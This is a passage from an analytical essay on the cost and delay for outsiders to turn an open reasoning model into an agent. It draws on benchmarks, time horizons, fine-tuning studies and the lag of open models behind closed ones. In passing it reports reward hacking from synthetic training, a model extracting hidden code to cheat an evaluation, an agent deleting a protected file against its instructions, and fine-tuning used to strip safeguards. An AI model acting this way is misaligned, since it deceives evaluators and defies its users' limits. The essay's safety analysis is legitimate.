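Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and says 85% of the total computing went into its additional training. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 score rose from 61.7% to 69.3%. Cursor found that training on synthetic tasks had made the model more prone to reward hacking. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed, so the size of the training set is unknown.

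As with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, further work on the same public weights produced better agents over time, and Cursor trained two within about four months. Others could likewise make repeated attempts to train a reasoner as an agent if its maker had withheld agentic training, although each of Cursor's attempts took the resources of a large company.

### Agents from the start

Moonshot and Zhipu had designed their models as agents before Prime Intellect or Cursor trained them further. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. To create agent runs to train it on, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from public code repositories, had language models invent over 20,000 more, and simulated users and tasks around them. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 the same month, after training it on synthetic agent runs as well as reasoning and code, so LIMI's 78 examples built on a great deal of earlier training.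 Moonshot built an agent first and added long reasoning later, in Kimi K2 Thinking, whereas DeepSeek did the reverse.

DeepSeek produced a strong reasoner first and caught up on agentic tasks within a year, so its late start doesn't seem to have left a lasting handicap. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the model beat Kimi K2 Thinking by 73.1% to 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, by 70.2% to 61.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual and by 46.4% to 35.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These are DeepSeek's own comparisons, and the harnesses were not always the same. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model line must learn to act from its first stages of training to become a good agent.

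The French company Mistral released an open coding agent, Devstral Small, in May 2025 and an open reasoning model, Magistral Small, a month later. Both descend from Mistral Small 3.1, and neither is a later version of the other, so the pair can't be used to measure the delay between a reasoner and its agentic successor. It does show that a company can develop reasoning and agentic abilities separately from one general model, which anyone who wanted to withhold agentic training would have to do.

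DeepSeek probably needed less than the seven months between R1 and V3.1 to turn its reasoning model into an agent. It was also working on long inputs and on combining two modes in one model, and it had no particular reason to rush out an agent. Cursor launched Composer 2 about two months after Kimi K2.5 was released, but it had already trained two Composer models and owned the environments and harness. Both intervals depended on the company's priorities and preparation as much as on how far the starting model was from being an agent.

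The amounts of training are also loose guides to $N$, because DeepSeek wanted to compete with the best closed models and Cursor wanted an agent that professional programmers would pay for.

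## Whether small fine-tunes hold up on long and unfamiliar tasks

Nearly all the scores that support a small $N$ come from short tasks with a clear end. Those studies count an agent as competent if it fixes a reported bug in a Python project and the hidden tests pass. Most of those bugs would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and somebody else had already found and described them. People who worry about autonomy usually have longer tasks in mind, such as running a research project unsupervised for days. A hundred training trajectories might be enough for the bug fixes but far too few for the research project.

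The evidence that a fine-tuned agent's skill carries over is fairly good for unfamiliar harnesses, mixed for unfamiliar kinds of work, and thin for tasks much longer than any it trained on.

### Measuring length in human time

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human working time of the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on each task and then had the model try it, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fitted a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time $t$, which can be written as

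$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. So a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone could rely on the model for four-hour jobs. Nor does it mean that the model works for four hours, since it may finish in minutes.

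METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR estimated about three and a half hours for GPT-5, from August 2025, before a March 2026 correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. As of May 2026, the highest value on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was 16 hours or more, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The longest of its original tasks took people about 16 hours, so when a model completes most of them, there is little data for fitting the upper end of the curve.

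Cheating makes recent horizon values even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

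The evidence is also limited to certain kinds of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of work. The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark designers favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to grade them, and that real work is messier. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. On his reading, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. His case depends on data that the companies chose to publish, and he says little about Anthropic because it has released less. But his argument applies more strongly to a fine-tune scored only on bug fixes.

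The fine-tuning studies report benchmark scores rather than time horizons, so their agents are hard to place on METR's scale. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) gives a rough idea of how open-weight models do on longer professional work. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and the best model completes only 12% of the tasks. Tamindir, a Turkish technology site, reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that agents had up to eight hours per task. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 2.7%. Large companies had trained both extensively as agents, so a model that an outsider fine-tuned on a few hundred bug fixes would probably do no better.

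### Errors over many steps

The usual argument that agents will struggle on long tasks is that small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the whole run, its chance of finishing $n$ steps is $p^n$. At 98% per step, it would finish a 50-step task 36% of the time, and at 99% it would finish 61% of the time. At either rate, it would finish a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. To finish 500 steps half the time, it would need to get about 99.86% of them right.

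Compounding errors are hard to see in bug fixes, because an agent that makes an error on 2% of steps can still do respectably over 30 or 40 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps the agent can finish at a given success rate. A fine-tune that makes an agent somewhat more careful therefore raises its bug-fixing score a lot but barely improves its chances of finishing a week of work.

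However, agents can repair their mistakes. In Kimi-Dev's SymPy task, for example, a command failed with a syntax error and the agent wrote the same check into a file instead. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step and $r$ the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs. If only the unrepaired errors ruin the run, the chance of success becomes

$$\left(1 - \varepsilon(1 - r)\right)^n$$

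| Correct steps | Errors repaired | Success over 50 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | none | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | none | 61% | 0.7% |
| 98% | 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 61% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. The formula slightly overstates the agent's performance, because repairs take extra steps and some of those fail too. Even so, on long tasks, whether fine-tuning teaches the agent to recover from errors probably matters more than whether it makes each step more accurate.

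How well an agent recovers from errors depends on the feedback it gets. A programming agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong, while a mistaken assumption in a legal memo may produce no signal at all. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, report that models correct themselves much more reliably when something outside the model checks the work. In one comparison they describe, the weakest of three models corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help, and the strongest corrected only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that a strong model makes fewer errors, but those it makes are deeper and harder for it to spot. These were older models, but if the pattern holds, better reasoning won't by itself raise $r$ on work that gives little feedback.

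### Where long runs break

If errors were independent, success would fall smoothly as tasks got longer, with the biggest losses over the first few steps. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted steps didn't count. Finding and buying a pair of headphones under $200, for example, takes eight. They lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks into one.

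One study tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and collected more than 3,100 trajectories. As tasks got longer, success generally held steady or declined slightly at first, then dropped sharply to near zero. The drop came almost immediately on the website and robot tasks, and much later on the operating system and database tasks. After the drop, the two models did about equally badly on everything except the robot tasks. Scores on short tasks would therefore have been little help in predicting where either model would break down.

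Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause, after checking its labels against a person's on 40 trajectories. Bad plans and forgetting accounted for many failures. Sometimes an agent lost information because its history had outgrown its context, and sometimes it ignored information that was still there. One agent was told not to modify sensitive system files and later ran a script that deleted one.

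They conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix this, and recommend better planning and memory. Their evidence for that conclusion is limited, because they tested two models from 2025 and did not vary size. METR's values have risen severalfold since then, though developers improved training and harnesses over that period as well as the underlying models.

Chen and colleagues consider independent errors a useful starting assumption, but one the evidence doesn't support. Some coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail, so a bad step seems to make later ones worse. In Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens, capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a confused loop and rarely recovered, and these failures didn't coincide with a full context window.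 On this evidence $r$ isn't fixed, and an agent may repair nearly all its errors for hours and then stop repairing any.

An agent can also finish its work and still fail its user. Harnesses shorten a long history by summarising it, and Chen and colleagues describe research in which the summaries dropped safety rules given at the start of the run. The agent then broke those rules, which had not been relevant to its work until that point.

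### Training on long runs

Short demonstrations contain few recoveries, so one remedy is to train on longer ones. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, from October 2026, is the most direct test of this so far. It introduces TerminalHorizon, a system that creates long command-line tasks automatically, and uses it to fine-tune Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

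The system begins with research into a real professional problem, and one agent turns the findings into a task with its own environment and grader. A second agent, which had no part in building the task, then tries to solve it. Its run often exposes work that the builder accidentally did in advance. For example, a task might ask the agent to implement a function that the environment already contains, so the agent only has to change one constant. The builder then removes the shortcut and the second agent tries again. Once a task passes, the system extends it with new requirements that build on earlier results.

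This produced 1,535 tasks in 25 professional fields. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each task twice, and the team kept 2,852 runs. The kept runs averaged about 53 turns, compared with 4 to 16 for nine other ways of generating such tasks. The teacher passed only half of a sample of 100 tasks, so many of the kept runs probably ended in failure. Ahmad and colleagues had also found that failed runs were worth keeping.

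The fine-tuned model beat the original on all 12 tests that the team ran. These are the seven agentic ones:

| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Command line | 46.3% | 55.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command line | 41.6% | 55.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command line | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| VitaBench | Food delivery, shops and travel | 20.5% | 31.8% |
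| τ²-bench Airline | Customer service | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| τ²-bench Retail | Customer service | 84.9% | 87.5% |

The other five tests measure reasoning without tools, mostly in mathematics, and scores rose by 1.0 to 6.6 points. The largest gain was on a set of 30 problems, where it amounts to two more correct answers. The results at least show that training on long runs did not harm the model's reasoning.

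Terminal-Universe-27B, which started from the same model and used the same harness as TerminalHorizon, trained on about 32,000 trajectories and scored 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. TerminalHorizon scored three points higher after training on fewer than a tenth as many trajectories. That difference is less than three of the test's 89 tasks, so the two models seem equally good.

Long trajectories contain more tokens, which partly explains why TerminalHorizon used fewer of them, but probably not entirely. Another model in the comparison, RST-27B, trained on about 327,000 trajectories and scored 49.4%. Runs on RST's tasks average about 11 turns, so its training data comes to roughly 3.5 million turns, compared with about 150,000 for TerminalHorizon.

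Trained on the same data, the versions of Qwen3.5 with 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters gained 14, 13 and 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. People who expect an overhang predict that a fixed amount of agentic training will add more to a stronger model, and across these sizes it barely did. All three models belong to one generation, though, so the comparison doesn't show what happens as developers improve their reasoning training.

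The experiment's main weakness as evidence about withholding agentic training is that it started with a capable agent. Qwen3.5-27B completed more than 40% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before the team fine-tuned it. The 2,852 trajectories improved an agent that someone else had trained, much as LIMI's 78 did.

### A new harness

The gain from a small fine-tune may not carry over to a different harness. LIMI lost most of its gain when the harness changed, but a more recent project's fine-tune held up better.

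*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, to do machine-learning engineering. The main test is 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent has up to 12 hours and one GPU for each competition, and its score is the share of competitions in which its entry would have won a medal.

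They trained in stages and measured the medal rate after each one:

| Stage | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.9% |
| General coding and tool-use trajectories | 47.0% |
| 636 trajectories of machine learning and science | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.7% |

The final score matched those of the much larger GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in the same harness. In Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the medal rate rose 27 points, from 42.4% to 69.7%. The gain in the project's own harness was 35 points, so nearly four-fifths of the improvement carried over.

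MLExpert probably transferred better than LIMI because it had learned more than a format. It trained on only 636 trajectories, but they came to about 302 million tokens, with some runs counted twice, which is three-quarters the size of Kimi-Dev's full set of 5,016 trajectories. It trained on them for eight epochs.

A better harness can also help. Chen and colleagues conclude that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better one. Anyone with a reasoning model's weights can therefore get it to handle longer tasks without any training, and can switch to better harnesses as they appear.

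### A new kind of work

TerminalHorizon trained on command-line work, so its gains on business tasks are evidence of transfer. Its score on AutomationBench tripled, but it still failed about five tasks in six, and the smaller gains in customer service could be chance. The training tasks came from 25 fields, so business work may not have been very different from its training.

MLExpert's skills carried over to other work in which an agent improves something step by step. Du and colleagues had it write a program that directs a small, fixed language model through competition mathematics problems. The small model then answered 43.7% of new problems correctly, compared with 23.3% using a program written by the starting model. Across 12 research tasks, such as designing a method for causal discovery, MLExpert beat the starting model on ten, tied on one and did worse on one.

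On ten tasks drawn from scientific papers, the fine-tuned model clearly surpassed the published result on five, while the starting model did so on none. These tasks were closer to the training data, because 224 of the 636 training trajectories were scientific experiments from the same family of journals. The result also comes from a single evaluation of ten tasks.

In all of these cases the agent ran an experiment, got a score and tried to improve it. Transferring to work without a score, such as negotiating a contract, would be a much bigger step, and none of these tests covers it.

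Agentic training doesn't always carry over to other kinds of task like this, as DeepSeek's experiment with search and coding showed. TerminalHorizon and MLExpert both started from recent Qwen models that already had some general agentic ability, which may be why the training from a few thousand specialised examples carried over as well as it did. An outsider starting from a reasoner without any agentic training might have to supply varied examples before the specialised ones helped on other tasks.

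### A longer task

TerminalHorizon's AutomationBench result provides little evidence about performance on longer tasks, because the test allows at most 50 steps and the training runs averaged 53. Kimi-Dev's final version was still solving more tasks past 70 turns, but its runs stopped at 100 turns.

The TerminalHorizon team also gave their model and the original four research problems with 12 hours for each. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how good the final solution is:

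| Problem | Score before | Score after | Hours worked before | Hours worked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing a warehouse robot | 14.6 | 39.7 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Estimating seabed friction from tides | 27.4 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 12 |
| Playing the puzzle game 2048 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 1.3 | 12 |
| Combining several views of a 3D scene | 21.9 | 49.0 | 0.2 | 12 |

On the last problem, the original model invented its own measure of quality, scored well on it and stopped after 12 minutes. The fine-tuned model tested its reconstruction by leaving out one view at a time, found gaps and kept improving the method. Nine in ten training examples had fewer than 98 turns, which is probably far shorter than 12 hours of work, so this is a sign that persistence can extend beyond the examples.

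This is weak evidence, however, because the team ran each model only once per problem. The original model could also work for a long time. On the robot problem, it worked for more than 11 hours and reached a solution nearly as good as the fine-tuned model's best, but then removed a key component and submitted something much worse. The fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to keep going and to hold on to its best version so far.

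Mistakes also matter less in these problems. An agent that keeps its best solution can fail a hundred times to improve it and lose only time, so errors don't multiply as they do in $p^n$. But when an agent moves a company's records to a new system, one unnoticed mistake early on can ruin all the later work.

The clearest evidence that training transfers to longer tasks comes from reading, not open-ended work. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave a model two tools, one to read a stretch of a document and one to start a fresh copy of itself on a subtask. No copy could hold more than 8,000 tokens in its context. Models that had not been trained with these tools used them badly. Several passed the whole question to a copy unchanged, and Claude Opus 4.6 started so many copies that a 100-question test cost more than $300.

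Sandlund then fine-tuned the same Qwen model that Du and colleagues had started from, using synthetic examples with documents of up to 14,000 tokens. He tested it on documents of up to 320,000 tokens, about 23 times as long. On RULER, a standard set of reading tests, the model's average score fell only from 0.95 at 10,000 tokens to 0.86 at 320,000. On OOLONG-synth, a harder test, it roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens, though GPT-5.4 had the whole document in its context.

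The method extends well to longer documents because each copy's job stays the same size. For tasks where order doesn't matter, each copy splits its part of the document in half and passes the halves to other copies, until the pieces are short enough to read. A document 23 times as long needs only four or five more rounds of splitting.

When order does matter, each copy reads one stretch, updates a running answer and passes it to the next, so the chain grows with the document. On RULER's version of this task, accuracy was 0.92 at 80,000 tokens, 0.84 at 160,000 and 0.64 at 320,000. If errors were independent, each doubling of length would square the score. Squaring the measured score at the previous length predicts 0.85 at 160,000 tokens and 0.71 at 320,000, slightly above the actual results. With only five questions at each length, the match is suggestive at best. Sandlund doesn't claim that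 the skill generalises fully, and a question about a document has a definite answer that the model can reach by a fixed procedure.

Reinforcement learning might teach recovery more directly, since the model would encounter its own mistakes. But a single reward at the end of a 12-hour run carries very little information, which is Ord's objection to long tasks. When Du and colleagues rewarded only the final result, the medal rate ended at 56.1%, below the 62.1% that supervised fine-tuning had already reached, though the difference is within the margin of error. They made progress by splitting each run at every experiment and giving all the decisions since the previous experiment the same reward, from $-1$ for a crash to about $+2$ for a gold-medal result. This method works only where a long task produces trustworthy scores along the way.

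The alternative is to imitate a teacher that can already do long tasks. TerminalHorizon used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an agent that a large company had trained. Without such a teacher, outsiders would have to rely on a reasoner's own successes, as Golubev and colleagues did on short bug-fixing tasks, but the reasoner would rarely succeed on tasks of 500 steps.

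## Who can add the training, at what cost and how soon

A developer who leaves agentic training out of a model can't stop others from adding it unless the developer also controls the weights. Someone with the weights of a strong reasoning model can add this training for short programming tasks in about a week, for one thousand to a few tens of thousands of dollars. People without the weights have to wait until another company publishes a comparable model, which in 2026 has taken roughly four to seven months.

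### Four kinds of access

Customers who reach a model only through a chat page or a programming interface can't change its parameters, so they can't add the training the developer withheld. The developer can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse, ban accounts, add filters and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

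Customers can still use such a model's answers to train a different one, as s1 did with long chains of thought. Companies make this harder by showing only a summary of the reasoning or only the final answer. Even a good copy would be just another reasoning model, which its owner would still have to train as an agent.

Some developers also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy, and the customer uses it through the interface without holding the weights. A customer could add agentic training this way if the service accepts trajectories. The developer can inspect the examples, test the new copy in a harness before giving the customer access, and shut it down later. But trajectories of bug fixes look like the ordinary software work that customers legitimately want to train on, and a hundred of them may be enough. Casper and colleagues note that several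 studies used fine-tuning services like these to break models' safeguards.

Once people can download a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can add whatever training they like. The developer can't see them do it or take the model back. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using or sharing existing copies. After release, the developer can influence the model only through what it has already built into the weights.

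A thief who steals the weights of a closed model can do everything with them that someone who downloads an open model can. The main difference is that only one group has the weights, and it may keep the theft quiet. Security can prevent the theft, but afterwards the developer has little control. Withholding agentic training gives some protection, because the thief has to spend time and money to turn the stolen reasoner into an agent. That protection disappears if the developer has privately trained an agentic copy to find out what the model could do and the thief takes that copy instead. The test copy therefore needs at least as much security as the product.

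### What 400 million tokens cost

The full training set in the Kimi-Dev experiments had about 5,000 trajectories of roughly 80,000 tokens each, or about 400 million tokens in total. Multiplying that total by a teacher model's price per token greatly underestimates the cost of generating the data, because the teacher reprocesses the earlier history at every turn.

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), measured the difference on 100 of the SWE-smith trajectories, rescaled to 32,000 tokens each. An average run took 35 calls to the teacher, which wrote 7,700 tokens, read about 24,000 tokens of new tool results and reprocessed 749,000 tokens of history.

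A run of 80,000 tokens is 2.5 times as long. If it also has 2.5 times as many turns, the repeated history grows by a factor of $2.5^2$, to about 4.7 million tokens. The whole set is then about 24 billion tokens, or 60 times the original 400 million. The bill grows by less than that because providers store the history between calls and usually charge between a tenth and a fifth of the price of new input for it.

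Recent prices for this kind of work come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the cost of an agent run of 100 million tokens at the prices that developers advertise. At those rates, the teacher's work would cost:

| Teacher | 100 million tokens | 5,000 trajectories | With 3.5 attempts for each one kept |
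|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | about $20,000 | about $71,000 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | $46 | about $11,000 | about $38,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open weights) | $1.19 | about $280 | about $1,000 |

The last column uses SWE-smith's ratio of attempts to training examples. The figures are rough because AISI's runs were simulated cyberattacks and may have had a different mix of new and repeated text. AISI also ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed from the advertised ones.

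The fine-tuning itself is cheap. Shen and colleagues paid about 5.6 cents per trajectory to train a 32-billion-parameter model, at $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100 GPU. Each trajectory took three passes over 32,000 tokens. At the same rate, three passes over 400 million tokens would cost about $700 for 350 GPU-hours. Training a 72-billion-parameter model would cost a little over twice as much, and training the largest open models perhaps ten times as much.

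Adding agentic training to a 32-billion-parameter model costs about $1,000 in total with DeepSeek V4-Pro as the teacher, $12,000 with GLM-5.2 and $21,000 with Claude Opus, not counting discarded runs. If the starting model were as well prepared as Kimi-Dev's final version, which needed only 100 trajectories to become a useful agent, the total would fall to between $20 and $420.

Training the starting model cost far more, but whoever fine-tunes it doesn't have to pay for that. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train. An H100 can do at most about $10^{15}$ per second, so 350 GPU-hours is at most $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about 3,000 times fewer. Even at the chip's top speed, which real training runs don't reach, training R1 would take more than a million GPU-hours and cost over $2 million at the same hourly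 rate.

### What Ai2 spent

Ai2's project provides a real budget to compare with these figures. The team had one researcher, two engineers, two advisors and 32 GPUs. Shen and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B, the same model Together AI had used for DeepSWE, and used only supervised fine-tuning.

They made the data cheap by dropping the tests. They picked a function at random from a public code project and told the teacher that there was a bug of a certain kind related to it, choosing from a list of 51 kinds. The teacher explored the code and made some change, and then wrote a description of that change in the style of a pull request. In a second run the teacher saw only the description and tried to reproduce the change. The researchers compared the two patches line by line:

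$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

Here $P_1$ is the first patch, $P_2$ is the second and $r$ is the share of the first patch's lines that reappear in the second. Shen and colleagues planned to keep only trajectories with a high $r$, but in training sets of up to about 7,400, trajectories that reproduced none of the first patch worked as well as those that reproduced all of it. They suspect that a student first needs to learn how to find its way around a project and turn a request into an edit, and that correct code matters more later.

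Their main experiment varied the number of trajectories and kept everything else fixed, with the open model GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher. The costs below include both generating the data and training:

| Trajectories | Resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified | Cost, buying the teacher's output | Cost, running the teacher on rented GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4% | none | none |
| 400 | 33.5% | $37 | $75 |
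| 1,500 | 38.9% | $138 | $280 |
| 7,400 | 44.0% | $679 | $1,382 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | $1,469 | $2,987 |

From 400 trajectories onwards, each doubling of the data added about 2.5 points, a gain between those for SWE-Dev's small model and SWE-smith. With a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6, the best model reached 49.5%, and 54.2% when it could use a longer context. Shen and colleagues put the cost of this model at about $2,000.

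Their estimates become much less reliable above that level. The main text puts the cost of matching Devstral Small 2, a stronger open coding model from Mistral, at $9,000, while the appendices give $6,000 to $47,000, depending on the teacher and on who runs it. Ai2's launch announcement gave $400 to $12,000, according to The Decoder. All of these figures come from extending a fitted curve beyond the measured points, so we can conclude only that the cost is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

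The low prices are also based on results from a single benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the only one on which the team tested its agents. The teacher wrote its descriptions with an example from that benchmark in the prompt, so at least the style of the training tasks matched the test. When Ai2's researchers used the agent in Claude Code, it worked well but kept trying to call a `submit` tool that didn't exist there.

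An outsider without a teacher would pay more. At $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSWE's reinforcement learning cost about $18,000 and brought the same starting model to 42.2%. Shen and colleagues reached 41.8% with 4,200 trajectories for less than $800. Larger projects cost much more. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 would have cost up to $1.5 million at the same hourly rate, and Cursor's Composer 2 used far more computing than that. A few thousand dollars is enough to train an agent that fixes about half of a set of short Python bugs, but there is no comparable estimate for one that could work unsupervised for days.

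### How long the delay lasts

The delay before outsiders have an agent as good as the withheld model could have been is the sum of three parts:

$$D = L + G + T$$

$L$ is the time until weights of comparable quality are public, $G$ is the time to gather trajectories, and $T$ is the time to train.

$T$ is the shortest, at about 11 hours for 350 GPU-hours of fine-tuning on Ai2's 32 GPUs. The estimate of $G$ assumes that the outsider runs GLM-4.5-Air on the same machines. Shen and colleagues needed 0.065 GPU-hours for each 32,000-token trajectory. Adjusting for length, 5,000 longer trajectories would take 800 to 2,000 GPU-hours, or one to three days. Software setup, failed runs and testing would probably stretch the whole job to a week or two for a competent team.

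Outsiders can also gather data before the weights are public, since a trajectory is only text. Ai2 has published more than 200,000 trajectories. However, old data doesn't always suit a new model. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned models on SWE-smith's trajectories, Qwen2.5-32B reached 32.6%, but the newer Qwen3-32B rose only from 24.4% to about 25%. The same number of trajectories made by Ai2's method, with the same teacher model, brought Qwen3-32B to 30%.

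$L$ is much longer. Epoch AI has measured it for general ability, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have reached a given score an average of four months after the best closed models. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about three months.

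AISI measured the lag for cyber skills alone and found it to be four to seven months for models released in 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On narrow tasks that test separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a web application, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February. AISI also tests whether models can attack simulated networks from start to finish. On one of these attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the long attack.

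This is what we would expect if open models had caught up faster on component skills than on sustained work. AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going, and only the second reason would be relevant to agentic training.

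Other measurements suggest that four months is towards the low end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The post also notes that people often run open models through outside providers who may degrade them, which would exaggerate the gap.

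For a closed model, the lag $L$ therefore accounts for nearly all of the delay. That lag depends on the developer keeping the weights closed, whether or not it withholds agentic training. GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were already agents when their makers released them, so people who wait for an open model as good as the closed one usually don't have to add any training.

For a model whose developer publishes the weights but leaves out agentic training, $L$ is zero and the delay shrinks to $G + T$. That is a week or two for an agent that fixes small bugs and probably nearer two months for a competitive product, judging by the interval between Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's Composer 2. Cursor was unusually well prepared, so others might take longer.

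### What a few months are worth

AISI values the lag because it gives defenders of computer systems time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similarly capable models without safeguards. A few months is enough to patch known flaws, but it is a short time for a hospital to replace old equipment or a parliament to pass a law.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about whether attackers or defenders make better use of such a period. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, argues that openness helps defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If Papadatos is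 right, months of warning help defenders more than attackers, which favours withholding.

The value of a delay also depends on how fast the frontier moves. METR's time horizon for frontier models roughly tripled between August 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, a six-month delay leaves outsiders with agents that can handle tasks only about a third as long as frontier agents can. Supporters of withholding can reasonably regard that as a useful margin, but it has to be re-established with every generation, because each new open model ends the delay for the last one.

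People who expect an overhang would value the same months of delay differently. On Christiano's central guesses, a day of delay has no net value, so neither do 200 days. But the low cost of adding the training also weakens their worry. If a team of five with 32 GPUs can turn an open reasoner into a coding agent for $2,000, many groups will do it within weeks of each release, and the hidden capability will emerge gradually. Their worry is stronger for long tasks, where only a few large companies can afford the training, and for closed models, which outsiders can't examine.

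The delay matters least to people such as Brandes, who fear what a model might do on its own initiative. They want the developer's own copy not to pursue goals, and it won't as long as the developer withholds the training. How quickly outsiders could train another copy matters to them mainly because those outsiders would then be running the kind of system they fear.

### What would lengthen it

Keeping the weights closed adds the most delay, but the developer doesn't control how long it lasts. That depends on how fast the makers of open models catch up, and in AISI's tests the lag between open and closed models has shrunk. Protecting the weights from theft keeps the delay from ending early but doesn't extend it.

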